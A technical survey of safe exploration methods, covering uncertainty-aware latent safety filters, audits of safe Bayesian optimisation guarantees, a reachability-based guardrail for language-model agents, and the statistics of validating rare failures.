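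Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, adds several small networks that learn to make the same predictions as the world model. Like ActSafe, it treats disagreement between networks as a sign of uncertainty. For $K$ networks with predicted distributions $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the uncertainty is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(f_k),$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of the pooled predictions, and the second is the average spread of each network's own prediction. If a falling block could bounce in many directions and all five networks predict the same wide spread, $u$ is zero. If they make five equally narrow predictions that do not overlap, $u$ is ln 5, or about 1.61. The subtraction thus separates ignorance from ordinary randomness.

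The designers then need a threshold $\epsilon$ above which disagreement counts as too high. In a simulated block task, they used 100 recordings that the networks had not trained on. For each recording, they noted the level that $u$ exceeded in only 5 per cent of steps, and they set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. A new recording of the same kind then has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying below $\epsilon$ in all but 5 per cent of its steps. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar movements, but it doesn't cover how many unfamiliar dangers the filter will catch, because the designers have no examples of those to calibrate on.

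The new safety score is

$$\tilde q = \min\{q(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. Too much disagreement makes the score negative, exactly as a spill does. The reachability calculation uses this score throughout, so the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations before it reaches them. If even the fallback action has a $u$ above the threshold, the robot halts and asks for human help.

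In the block task, the arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning policy from 1,000 random starting positions, and also used an imitation policy as the proposer.

| Proposer | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning policy | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
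| Reinforcement learning policy | Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning policy | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation policy | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation policy | Without uncertainty | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation policy | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

The imitation policy failed more often with the filter that did not account for uncertainty than with no filter. An overconfident filter can therefore do harm by replacing the proposer's action with one whose result it cannot predict. UNISafe reduced failures in both cases but left more than a quarter of the imitation policy's runs unfinished.

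Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay 50 recordings in which a robot had knocked down a Jenga tower, a stack of loose wooden blocks. The tower fell in 82 per cent of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8 per cent with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that measuring disagreement helped the robot avoid collapses, but it doesn't show whether the robot could still have finished the game, since the recorded actions had all led to a collapse.

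The benefit of UNISafe depends on how many failures the training data contain. In a simulated car task, Seo and colleagues added random drives, some of which hit the obstacle, to 1,000 safe ones. With 50 random drives, the average accuracy on safe and unsafe states was 84 per cent for the ordinary filter and 93 per cent for UNISafe. With 500, both reached 97 per cent. A team that can record many failures may not need UNISafe's extra networks, but an agent that must explore without failures cannot collect such data.

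### When the networks agree and are wrong

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery patch in a simulated car's path that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The images looked familiar, so UNISafe's networks still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle. In a more complex task, putting a globe on a shelf with a robot arm without toppling a vase, the networks often disagreed. After Cao and Bansal altered the timing of the model or the images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the methods they tested, but it stalled in many runs.

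Their own method measures the world model's errors directly, by comparing the predicted latent state after each step with the one the encoder computes from the new image. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest $V$ it finds in that region. When the car entered the slippery patch, the errors rose sharply and the filter steered away in time.

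Cao and Bansal also made 480 runs with a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of four methods, they replayed recordings of 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of three conditions. When the images reached the model ten frames (about two-thirds of a second) late, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter. UNISafe also did well when the arm jerked the tomato out, because its networks flagged that movement as unfamiliar.

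The theorem behind the method guarantees much less than these results suggest. With the settings of the tomato test, it guarantees that in at least 75 per cent of ten-second runs, the prediction error will exceed the chosen radius in no more than about 56 per cent of steps. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may not hold once the filter begins to intervene. Because the method reacts to errors only after they happen, it may be too late if the first bad prediction leads straight to a failure.

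*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) tries to prepare for such errors by adding disturbances to the world model's predictions. In its simulated block-pouring task, the ordinary filter overestimated safety and intervened too late.

### When the latent state leaves out the hazard

All these filters fail if the encoder discards the part of the image needed to judge safety. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this in a simulated maze with a ball and one movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. Each filter had a threshold meant to let through about 2 per cent of dangerous actions.

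| Use of the safety labels | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block collisions let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier added to an unchanged world model | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Labels added to the world model's training | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on the labels | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The world model's encoder received images of the block but retained almost no information about it. The first filter still met its overall target of 2 per cent because most dangerous actions involved a wall, but it let through 15 per cent of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. With a filter that used the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, while collisions with walls fell from 37 to 6 per cent of runs and collisions with the block from 11 to 1 per cent.

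These results come from one maze and one type of world model. The filter for the Skittles bag used the first design with a different encoder, so the figures do not show how much that encoder missed.

### A safety value for language-model agents

A language model can also act as an agent, for example by ordering goods or giving driving instructions. Its usual safeguard is a *guardrail*, a check that blocks harmful text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that blocking is not always safe, since a car heading for an obstacle will hit it if the agent refuses to steer. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, applies the same reachability calculation to text.

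The latent state is the language model's internal encoding of recent observations and actions. An action is text, such as an answer that selects a steering direction. Failure depends on what happens in the world, not on how the text is worded, so the safety function for a shopping agent is the budget minus the total in the cart.

| Test | State | Goal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Car's position and heading, described in text with the distances to obstacles | Drive to the right-hand end of the road | Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road |
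| Shopping | Contents of the cart, read from the text of a web page | Bring the cart within budget before checkout | A total above $50 at checkout |
| Driving advice | As in driving, with a simulated person at the wheel | As in driving | As in driving |

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model with one billion parameters to estimate the lowest safety value that would follow each possible output. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, lets the agent's action through if this value is positive and otherwise writes a safer one. It does not need access to the agent's internal workings, so it can protect different agents.

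When ReGuard steered the car by itself, it reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A controller with exact knowledge of the car's state failed in 13.2 per cent. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training on the task, failed in 59.4 per cent. ReGuard approved 99 per cent of the actions from which its fallback policy could recover, but detected only 56 per cent of the unrecoverable ones. This is a serious weakness, because a safety filter has to catch dangerous actions.

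Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, that they trained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. This LlamaGuard version had the lowest failure rate when protecting other agents, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action. Adding a recovery policy hardly improved its success rate, because it often detected danger too late to avoid failure.

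The shopping test had only eight starting carts, and the agent could remove at most five items from each. ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no special training, each kept seven of the eight carts within budget. The untrained version of ReGuard's model kept five within budget.

In the driving-advice test, another language model played the driver, and ReGuard gave advice when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. This reduced the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent, or from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent when the driver responded only to urgent warnings. The experimenters had put the correct safe direction in ReGuard's prompt, so these figures measure how well it could persuade a simulated driver, not whether it could work out the safe direction itself.

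ReGuard learns from simulated failures, so it needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for language-model agents lack one. ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of failure. The Skittles filter has the same limitation, since a new constraint requires a new safety value. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works towards filters that accept a constraint stated in words. In this work, a written prompt is used to have short sequences of robot images judged against the constraint.

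## How learned safety functions go wrong

The safety theorems for SafeOpt, SafeMDP and GoOSE hold only if the executor's confidence intervals are wide enough to contain the true safety function. Designers usually choose narrower intervals, as Turchetta and colleagues did when they fixed β at 3 in the GoOSE experiments. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested how these narrower intervals affect safety. They knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used the intervals its proof requires.

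### An audit of the shortcut

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions of one variable, all with a norm of 10. The norm measures a function's complexity, and the theorems need an upper limit $B$ on it. Each function was both the objective and the safety function. The safety limit was slightly below the function's average value, so every function had unsafe inputs. SafeOpt was given the correct kernel and a slope limit 10 per cent above the function's true steepest slope. They ran it 10,000 times on each function, with 20 rounds per run and new noise each time.

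The table compares a fixed β of 2 with multipliers calculated from three values of $B$. The last row is LoSBO, the replacement that Fiedler and colleagues propose. Performance is the value at each method's top-rated point as a share of the highest value, with both measured from the safety limit.

| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started | Performance |
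|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B$ = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B$ = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B$ = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The shortcut caused a violation in about 4% of runs on average, but in more than 25% on the worst function. The worst case matters because a team with one machine faces one function and can't tell beforehand whether it is a bad one. The rates depend on how the experimenters generated the functions and where they put the safety limit, so they don't predict how often a real robot would fail. But they show that the shortcut can fail badly even when the kernel and the slope limit are right.

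In another test, of the intervals alone, the true function left its interval somewhere in an average of 27 per cent of data sets when β was 2. The rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. According to the paper, the readings covered only 0 to 1, while the check covered −2 to 2, so some of these errors may have occurred far from any reading.

The direct fix is to calculate β properly. Fiedler and colleagues use a formula that depends on the readings the agent has actually taken, rather than on the most information any set of readings could provide. With the correct $B$, this version had no violations in a million runs, but in 30 per cent of them the agent never started exploring.

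### The unknown limit in the multiplier

In GoOSE's theorem, the multiplier is $B$ plus a term that depends on the noise level, the information $\gamma$ that the readings could reveal and the allowed probability of failure $\delta$. If the noise level is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 20 and $\delta$ is 0.05, this term is about 1.96, so the multiplier is about 4.0 when $B$ is 2 and about 12.0 when $B$ is 10. The version that Fiedler and colleagues quote has a smaller constant, which reduces the added term to about 0.7 but leaves $B$ unchanged.

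An agent cannot obtain a safe value of $B$ only by taking more measurements in the region it already knows. If the kernel has a peak value of 1, a single kernel-shaped bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. When two such features are far apart, their squared norms add, so a bump of height 3 and a distant pit of depth 4 have a combined norm of 5. An agent that has measured only the bump would calculate a norm of 3, missing the contribution from the pit, which is the dangerous part of the function.

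Fiedler and colleagues review the many exact expressions for the norm and find none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Some give only lower limits when applied to a finite number of points. Others use the function's frequencies, which explains why rapid variation raises the norm but does not give a number for an unknown function. An upper limit can't be found by trial and error either, because safety has to hold from the first experiment. A very high guess can leave the agent unable to explore further, and nobody knows how high a guess has to be to count as cautious.

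### A slope limit in place of the norm

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) removes the Gaussian process from the safety test. After a reading $y$ at $x$, it certifies every $x'$ for which

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0,$$

where $E$ is a limit on the measurement error and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. If a rover measures 6, the error is at most 1 and $q$ changes by at most half a degree per metre, it can certify everything within 10 metres. The true value at the measured point is at least 5, and it can't fall to zero in less than 10 metres.

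If $E$ and $L$ are right, safety is guaranteed with certainty, not just with some probability. The Gaussian process is still used to choose where to measure, so a poor β or kernel can slow the search but not make it unsafe. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues set $E$ to twice the true noise limit, because otherwise a safe point close to the safety limit could produce a reading below zero and set off a false alarm.

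No proof shows that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it doesn't in some unusual cases. It also requires noise to be bounded, which normally distributed noise is not. Above all, the designer still has to know $L$, and LoSBO may classify unsafe inputs as safe if the value is too low. The audit's experiments calculated $L$ from the true function, which no real operator knows.

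Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the slope limit $L$ from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. A slope limit is an improvement over a norm because an engineer can understand what it means and argue about whether it is right, but setting it still requires outside knowledge.

### Estimating the limit from data

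Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that LoSBO replaces the unknown norm with two unknowns, a slope limit and a noise limit, and that the slope limit is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They instead estimate the norm during the search. *PACSBO* (2024) had also done this, but without a safety proof for the whole algorithm.

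In each round, the software generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings so far, apart from noise, and calculates the norm of each. It then discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as $B$. With the paper's settings, it may discard nearly 8 per cent of the norms. The random functions differ widely at first, which makes the estimate of $B$ high, but they become more alike as readings accumulate.

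In a test, the estimate was too low for only two of 200 artificial functions. The test was favourable because the experimenters built those functions from random combinations of kernels, much as the software builds its own. The proof assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones, but Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution of real functions. Even if the assumption holds, the settings in the experiments guarantee only about an 89 per cent chance (0.90 × 0.99) that the whole search is safe.

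The method also calculates separate norms for small regions around each reading. This helps because the safety function is often roughest in dangerous areas that the agent will never enter, so a single norm for the whole space would make the agent too cautious everywhere else.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), who include contributors to the audit and to the reply, confirm in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that finite data generally give only an underestimate of the norm. Their method measures a function on finer and finer grids, calculates the norm of the simplest function that fits each set of points, and extrapolates to the value these norms approach.

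For one sine curve, the true norm was 21.192. The method's direct estimate was 21.190, slightly too low, and its separate estimate of an upper limit was 21.288. According to the paper, the estimated upper limit was always high enough when the true norm was known, but its table includes one exception, 4.49873 against a true value of 4.49880. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it shows that the estimate is not a strict limit.

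Reaching this accuracy required up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. The method also requires noise-free readings and the freedom to measure anywhere, including unsafe places. It suits engineers who want to replace a slow controller that they can run on a computer as often as they like. It cannot be used on a rover exploring terrain where the locations of craters are still unknown.

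Practice has changed little since the audit. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, report that most practical applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. They accept that this often invalidates the guarantee but say it may still make the search usefully cautious. That defence is reasonable if a failed experiment only wastes an afternoon, but poor if it destroys the only machine.

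### A lengthscale that is too long

If the kernel's lengthscale is too long, the model treats a reading on safe ground as strong evidence about distant ground the agent has never measured.

Suppose the rover takes one reading of 6, and a ditch 8 metres ahead has a $q$ of −6. As in the earlier track example, the model starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the noise variance is 1 and β is 2. The table shows the model's predictions at the ditch.

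| Lengthscale | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4.31 | 6.91 | −9.51 | Stay away |
| 20 m | 5.48 | 3.95 | −2.42 | Stay away |
| 40 m | 5.82 | 2.21 | 1.41 | Certified |

With these settings, the executor certifies everything within 0.275 lengthscales of the reading, which is 2.7 metres for a lengthscale of 10 metres and 11 metres for one of 40. Raising β to 3 reduces the 11 metres to 6.8, which would protect the rover from this ditch but not from one 6 metres away.

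The audit tested the same fourfold error, with the model's lengthscale set to four times that of the kernel that generated the functions. $B$ was correct and the software calculated β properly, but violations still occurred. The paper reports them in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) on the worst function. An average can't be higher than the worst case, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Either would be far above the 1 per cent that the theorem was supposed to allow.

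Fitting the lengthscale to the agent's own readings can make the problem worse, because those readings come from safe areas, which are often smoother than the rest. Stenger and colleagues cite a study by Wischnewski and others that traced safety violations to badly chosen model settings, and Safe Stochastic Explorer attributes most of its own violations to the same cause. Many practitioners therefore choose a short lengthscale beforehand and keep it fixed.

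This is the best simple remedy, but it slows the search. In the audit, performance fell further with the lengthscale at a fifth of its correct value than at four times that value. Stenger and colleagues also point out that it is not always clear how to choose the settings for a truly unknown function.

### Safety that changes abruptly

Even a well-chosen lengthscale fails at a cliff. If the rover in the last example measures 6 at a point 2 metres from the edge, a lengthscale of 10 metres leads it to certify ground as safe up to 0.7 metres past the edge. Readings on the plateau would not reveal the drop, and because the drop is vertical, it exceeds any finite slope limit.

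Control systems can have similar edges. Tokmak and colleagues (2025) describe a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a constant $a$ at every step. If $a$ is 0.9999, a distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps, but if $a$ is 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. An engineer who changed $a$ from 0.9999 to 1.0001 would see almost no difference at first.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the unknown function be smooth. The designer supplies a way to generate random functions like the unknown one, and these may include sudden jumps. The software adjusts each random function to fit the readings, then uses the lowest and highest values at each point as the bounds. If some of these functions drop sharply just past the last reading, the lower bound there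 is low and the agent avoids that area.

The guarantee requires the real function to come from the same distribution as the random ones. The agent has no protection from cliffs if the designer leaves them out of the random functions, and it hardly moves if the designer puts them everywhere. The number of random functions needed also rises with grid size. For one unknown function on a grid of 100 points, the theorem's formula requires roughly 4,700 of them to guarantee a 95 per cent chance of containing the function, with 99 per cent confidence. The method had no violations while tuning the controller of a real rotary pendulum, but one tuning session provides little evidence about rare failures.

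Where a sensor can measure the distance to the edge from afar, using that distance as the safety function is still the simpler answer.

### Too few failures to learn from

A Gaussian process trained on numerical safety measurements can learn from near misses, because the measurements show how close the agent came to the limit. A classifier or safety critic trained on yes-or-no labels needs examples of failure, and a careful agent produces very few, as García and Fernández's business simulation showed.

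A critic is also hard to check when failures are scarce. Suppose a critic recognises all 20 failures in a test set. A critic that misses 13.9 per cent of failures would do this one time in twenty, so the designers can be only 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below about 14 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 per cent, they would need to test the critic on about 300 failures with no misses.

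When a controller becomes unstable and the operators stop the experiment early, there may be no performance value to record. Stenger and colleagues describe several ways to handle such crashes. The simplest gives every crashed run a fixed penalty, but this can create an artificial jump in the data that a Gaussian process models badly. Another fills in the missing value with one based on the model's own pessimistic prediction. A third trains a separate classifier, which has its own settings to choose. All three learn from crashes that have already happened, so they suit cases where a crash does no lasting damage.

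For dangerous systems, the best remedy is to produce failures in a simulator or under close supervision. In the simulated car task by Seo and colleagues, adding more random drives, some of which crashed, made the ordinary filter much more accurate. But somebody has to build the simulator or pay for the damage, and the failures they think to produce may not be the ones that occur later. Disagreement between networks can expose some of the gaps, as it did before a typical cart-pole mistake, but world models can also all make the same wrong prediction.

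### Change between training and use

A correct safety certificate can become wrong when conditions change, for example if frost loosens a slope or a motor wears. SafeMDP and GoOSE keep the tightest bounds found so far, which makes sense only if $q$ stays the same. If the ground becomes less safe, they keep an old lower bound that is now too high.

Tokmak and colleagues (2025) tested a change of this kind. They trained policies in standard simulations and then altered the environments, for example by adding wind to a spacecraft landing task. The old policies were still safe but no longer the best, so the agent had to adjust them without crashing. SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm caused frequent violations, including crashes of the lander. With a high guess, it mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early. Their method stayed safe and improved the reward in all six environments. This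 is encouraging, but each search began from a policy that was still safe after the change, and a larger change could make that policy unsafe.

Stenger and colleagues describe two main ways to deal with continuing change. One deletes old data, either at regular intervals or when the software detects a change. The other includes time in the model, so that old readings count for less, but it requires the designer to know how fast conditions can change. If the rover has a lower bound of 2.01 on a slope and $q$ can fall by at most 0.1 a day, the certificate lasts 20 days. If $q$ can actually fall by 0.2 a day, the certificate is valid for only 10 days.

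Deleting data avoids that assumption but discards valid readings along with outdated ones. The certified set shrinks, and the agent has to measure the same areas again. If it deletes data only after detecting a change, it may already be in an area that has become unsafe.

If the cause of a change can be observed beforehand, such as the temperature or the load on a drone, the designer can add it to the model as an input and calculate the certified set for current conditions only. Old data then stays useful when the same conditions return. However, the agent needs readings across many conditions, and the method doesn't protect against changes whose cause isn't recorded.

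### Harms that the safety function leaves out

The rover's safety function measures only slope, so perfectly flat ground gets the highest possible value even if it is soft sand that the wheels may sink into. The rover may therefore be lost even if the Gaussian process predicts the slope exactly and the proof is correct.

Better statistics cannot fix this because the designer chose the wrong thing to measure. Learned filters can have the same fault. In the maze tests by Mootz and colleagues, the filter that did not account for the movable block still met its overall target, so a designer who checked only the total would have missed the problem.

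The usual remedy is to give each known harm its own safety function and certify a state only if it passes all of them. To keep the total chance of failure at 5 per cent with ten functions, the designer can allow each one 0.5 per cent, which raises the multiplier in the earlier example with $B$ at 2 only from 3.96 to 4.05. The practical burden is much larger than this statistical one, because each function needs a sensor, a lengthscale and its own $B$, which is unknown. The certified set also shrinks with every added function.

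Some harms have no obvious formula. Stenger and colleagues give comfort as an example, and note that engineers who try to write a formula for it can end up tuning the formula instead of the controller. An alternative is to show a person the results of two experiments, ask which is better, and fit a model to the answers. The model can include things that no sensor records, but this method takes human time, and the person can judge an experiment only after it has happened. The method therefore can't make the first trial safe, and it fails for harms that the person doesn't notice, such as slow damage inside a motor.

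### How many test runs are enough

If nobody can verify the assumptions behind a proof, the obvious alternative is to run the finished system many times and count violations. For rare failures, this takes a very large number of runs. If a system has a violation in a fraction $p$ of its runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all go well is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent at that rate:

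$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

The tester therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a violation. The table shows the highest violation rate that can't be ruled out, at the same confidence, after other numbers of violation-free runs.

| Independent runs without a violation | Violation rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 25, as in the quadcopter test of ITL | 11.3% |
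| 80, as in the grid test of Safe Stochastic Explorer | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system commits a violation in no more than 1 in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs if there are no violations, or about 4,740 if there is one. At ten minutes each, 3,000 runs take 500 hours. To have a good chance of passing the test, the system has to be much safer than 1 in 1,000. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation. For a 90 per cent chance, its true rate has to be about 1 in 28,000.

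Even a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 journeys may be too high. A fleet that makes 1,000 journeys at that rate has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later use. Repeating one route 3,000 times tests only that route. Similarly, the audit's million violation-free runs with the correct $B$ used only 100 functions. They show that violations on those functions are extremely rare, but if each function counts as one independent test, up to 3 per cent of similar functions could still allow violations.

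Testers also have to restart the count of runs when the system changes. If designers find a violation in run 2,000 and adjust β, the earlier runs tested a different executor. An agent that keeps learning changes after every reading, so testers have to repeat the whole learning process from the seed set and count each repetition as one run. A simulator makes thousands of repetitions practical, but the resulting failure rate applies to the real machine only to the extent that the simulator reproduces how that machine fails.

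## Why separating goals from safe travel reduces risk, and where it does not

Designers separate the proposer from the executor because they expect this to lower risk, even though the executor's safety function may be wrong. The table compares eight cases, including SafeMDP and ActSafe, which explore without an outside proposer. Two cases are the grid and open-ground versions of the method in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026).

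| Method | Who proposes goals | What it learns | What it must know in advance | What it guarantees | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Nobody; the agent maps all it safely can | Safety function | Movement, Lipschitz constant, roughness limit, seed set | Every visited state is safe, with high probability | No unsafe moves in 525 rounds on a Martian map |
| GoOSE | A search algorithm, a person or the task | Safety function | Movement, roughness limit, seed set | Every visited state is safe, with high probability, for any proposals | 30% of SafeMDP's readings on Martian maps; no count of violations |
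| Safe Stochastic Explorer, grid | A search algorithm, a person or the task | Safety function | Movement probabilities, Lipschitz constant, seed set | No skid leads to unsafe ground, if the bounds are valid | No violations in 80 runs |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, open ground | A search algorithm, a person or the task | Safety function | Spread of landing errors, model settings, safe start | An approximate bound at each landing; no assured return | Violations in 6.8% of 425 runs |
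| Frozen safety policy | A random draw of targets | Safety policy and critics | A simulator and a measure of distance from failure | Nothing | 0 to 27 mistakes in a cart-pole run |
| ActSafe | Nobody at first, then the task reward | Dynamics | Cost function, one safe policy | Expected cost of each episode stays within budget | No safety cost on the pendulum and cart-pole |
| SageMPC | The operators, through a loss function | Safety function | Exact dynamics, a set where the agent can stay safely | Safety at every moment, with high probability | No violations in three simulated car environments |
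| Latent safety filter | A person or an imitation policy, which proposes movements | World model and safety value | Labelled recordings, including failures | Nothing | Spills in 4 of 15 runs, against 11 of 15 without it |

In these eight cases, only methods that require knowledge of how the agent moves guarantee safety at every visited state. The frozen safety policy and the latent safety filter don't require it, but they learn from failures and don't guarantee safety.

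### A bad proposer costs time, if the bounds are valid

Turchetta and colleagues proved that GoOSE's safety guarantee holds whatever goals are proposed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the confidence bounds are correct at every state and in every round, and the agent visits only certified states. If the proposer kept suggesting craters as goals, the rover would waste readings but stay out of the craters.

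*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for safety filters. A *perfect filter* replaces any action that could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely, and leaves all other actions alone. If an episode starts inside that set, the agent never leaves it, whatever policy proposes the actions, so an untrained network that outputs random actions is as safe as a fully trained one. This result allows no probability of failure because it assumes the filter makes no mistakes.

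A learned filter makes mistakes, and the goal proposer affects which ones the agent encounters. *Not an Accident* (2026) reports that badly chosen goals could make every humanoid-robot safety filter it tested fail.

GoOSE's experiments also lack the theorem's protection, because they fix the confidence multiplier $\beta$ at 3. If the model is right, the true safety value falls below a lower bound of three standard deviations at about 0.13 per cent of states, or about 13 cells on a map of 10,000. Many of those cells will still be safe, since a value can be below its bound and above zero. But a proposer that happens to select the unsafe ones could send the rover to them. The theorem's larger multiplier covers all 10,000 cells at once, so its protection doesn't depend on which cells the proposer selects.

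### Fewer steps on irrelevant ground

An agent that knows its goal can also avoid exploring areas it doesn't need to cross. Suppose each step carries an independent 0.1 per cent risk of a violation. The chance of at least one violation in $n$ steps is then $1 - 0.999^n$, so an agent that needs 500 steps instead of 1,500 roughly halves its risk, from 78 to 39 per cent.

The calculation does not apply to a guarantee that covers all the steps together, such as GoOSE's theorem, which limits the chance of any violation during the whole run to $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the limit is 5 per cent whether the agent takes 500 steps or 1,500. If the bounds are right, every step is safe, however many the agent takes, and the chance that the bounds are wrong in any state or round is at most 5 per cent. To keep the limit at 5 per cent, the theorem's multiplier has to grow as readings accumulate.

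A shorter journey reduces risk when designers fix $\beta$ at 2 or 3, because the theorem no longer covers the run. It also reduces exposure to hazards that the safety function leaves out, such as a wheel that may break at any moment. But the risks of different steps are rarely independent. If movement is predictable and the ground doesn't change, a patch that was safe to cross once stays safe, so only new patches add risk. If the rover can skid, every crossing may add risk.

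The size of the saving depends on whether the designer counts readings or travel. On the Martian maps, GoOSE took fewer readings than SEO but travelled about 18 times as far. If SafeMDP's journey took 1,500 steps and distance were proportional to steps, GoOSE would take about 190 and SEO about 10. At the same illustrative risk of 0.1 per cent a step, the chance of a violation would be 78 per cent for SafeMDP, 17 per cent for GoOSE and 1 per cent for SEO. SEO has no separate proposer and weighs the goal and safety in a single calculation, so the saving comes from knowing the goal and doesn't require a separate executor.

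### One safety function for many goals

GoOSE's measurements of the safety function remain valid when the operators choose a new goal. If a rover has certified a route across a plain as safe, it can use that route to reach any later destination. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues apply the same idea to neural networks and argue that what counts as safe does not depend on the agent's goals.

Reusing the safety policy across tasks can save a lot of training. On the cart-pole, the safety policy took 2 million steps to pretrain, and the goal policy then took another 500,000. At those rates, ten new tasks would take 7 million steps with one shared safety policy, and 25 million if the designers repeated the pretraining for each task.

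A shared safety policy may still be less accurate for some goals than for others. On the cart-pole, the goal policy took the cart into states that the safety policy had seldom visited in training, and the safety policy's failures occurred there. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by continuing to train the safety filter while the task policy learns. It also keeps older examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe states so that the filter remains accurate on them as the task policy changes. But the filter is still trained mostly on states that one task produces, so a new task may require further training.

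For some tasks, the definition of safety also has to change. Shinde and colleagues point out that many methods define safety as avoiding collisions, but that definition would forbid their robot arm from pushing containers aside to cross a shelf. Their 18-degree tilt limit may be reasonable for a closed can, but a full cup of tea would spill at a much smaller angle, so an arm that handles both needs to detect which one it is touching.

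Falling over is normally a failure for a walking robot, but Zhang and colleagues trained a humanoid to keep clear of a protected region that represents a person. After a strong push, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the person. A safety function that counted every fall as a violation would rule out the least harmful response.

### Testing the safety function separately

Engineers can test a separate safety function before anyone has chosen a task. They can compare its values with sensor readings, or give it a fixed set of dangerous actions and count how many it allows. Oh and colleagues argue that a strict rule against any failure also makes a system easier to audit, because engineers can state the conditions under which the system should never fail.

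Testing the safety function separately can reveal weaknesses that overall results hide. The text guardrail ReGuard steered a simulated car to its goal in most runs, but a direct test of its safety value showed that it missed nearly half of the unrecoverable actions. If a single network were trained for both reward and safety, engineers would find it harder to tell whether a crash came from a poor estimate of danger or from too little weight on avoiding it.

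But the result of such a test depends on which states it includes. Suppose a filter misses 1 per cent of dangerous actions in familiar states and 50 per cent in unfamiliar ones. If one in a thousand of the dangerous actions in the test occurs in an unfamiliar state, the measured miss rate is about 1.05 per cent. If a new goal policy raises that share to one in ten, the miss rate becomes 5.9 per cent, although the filter hasn't changed.

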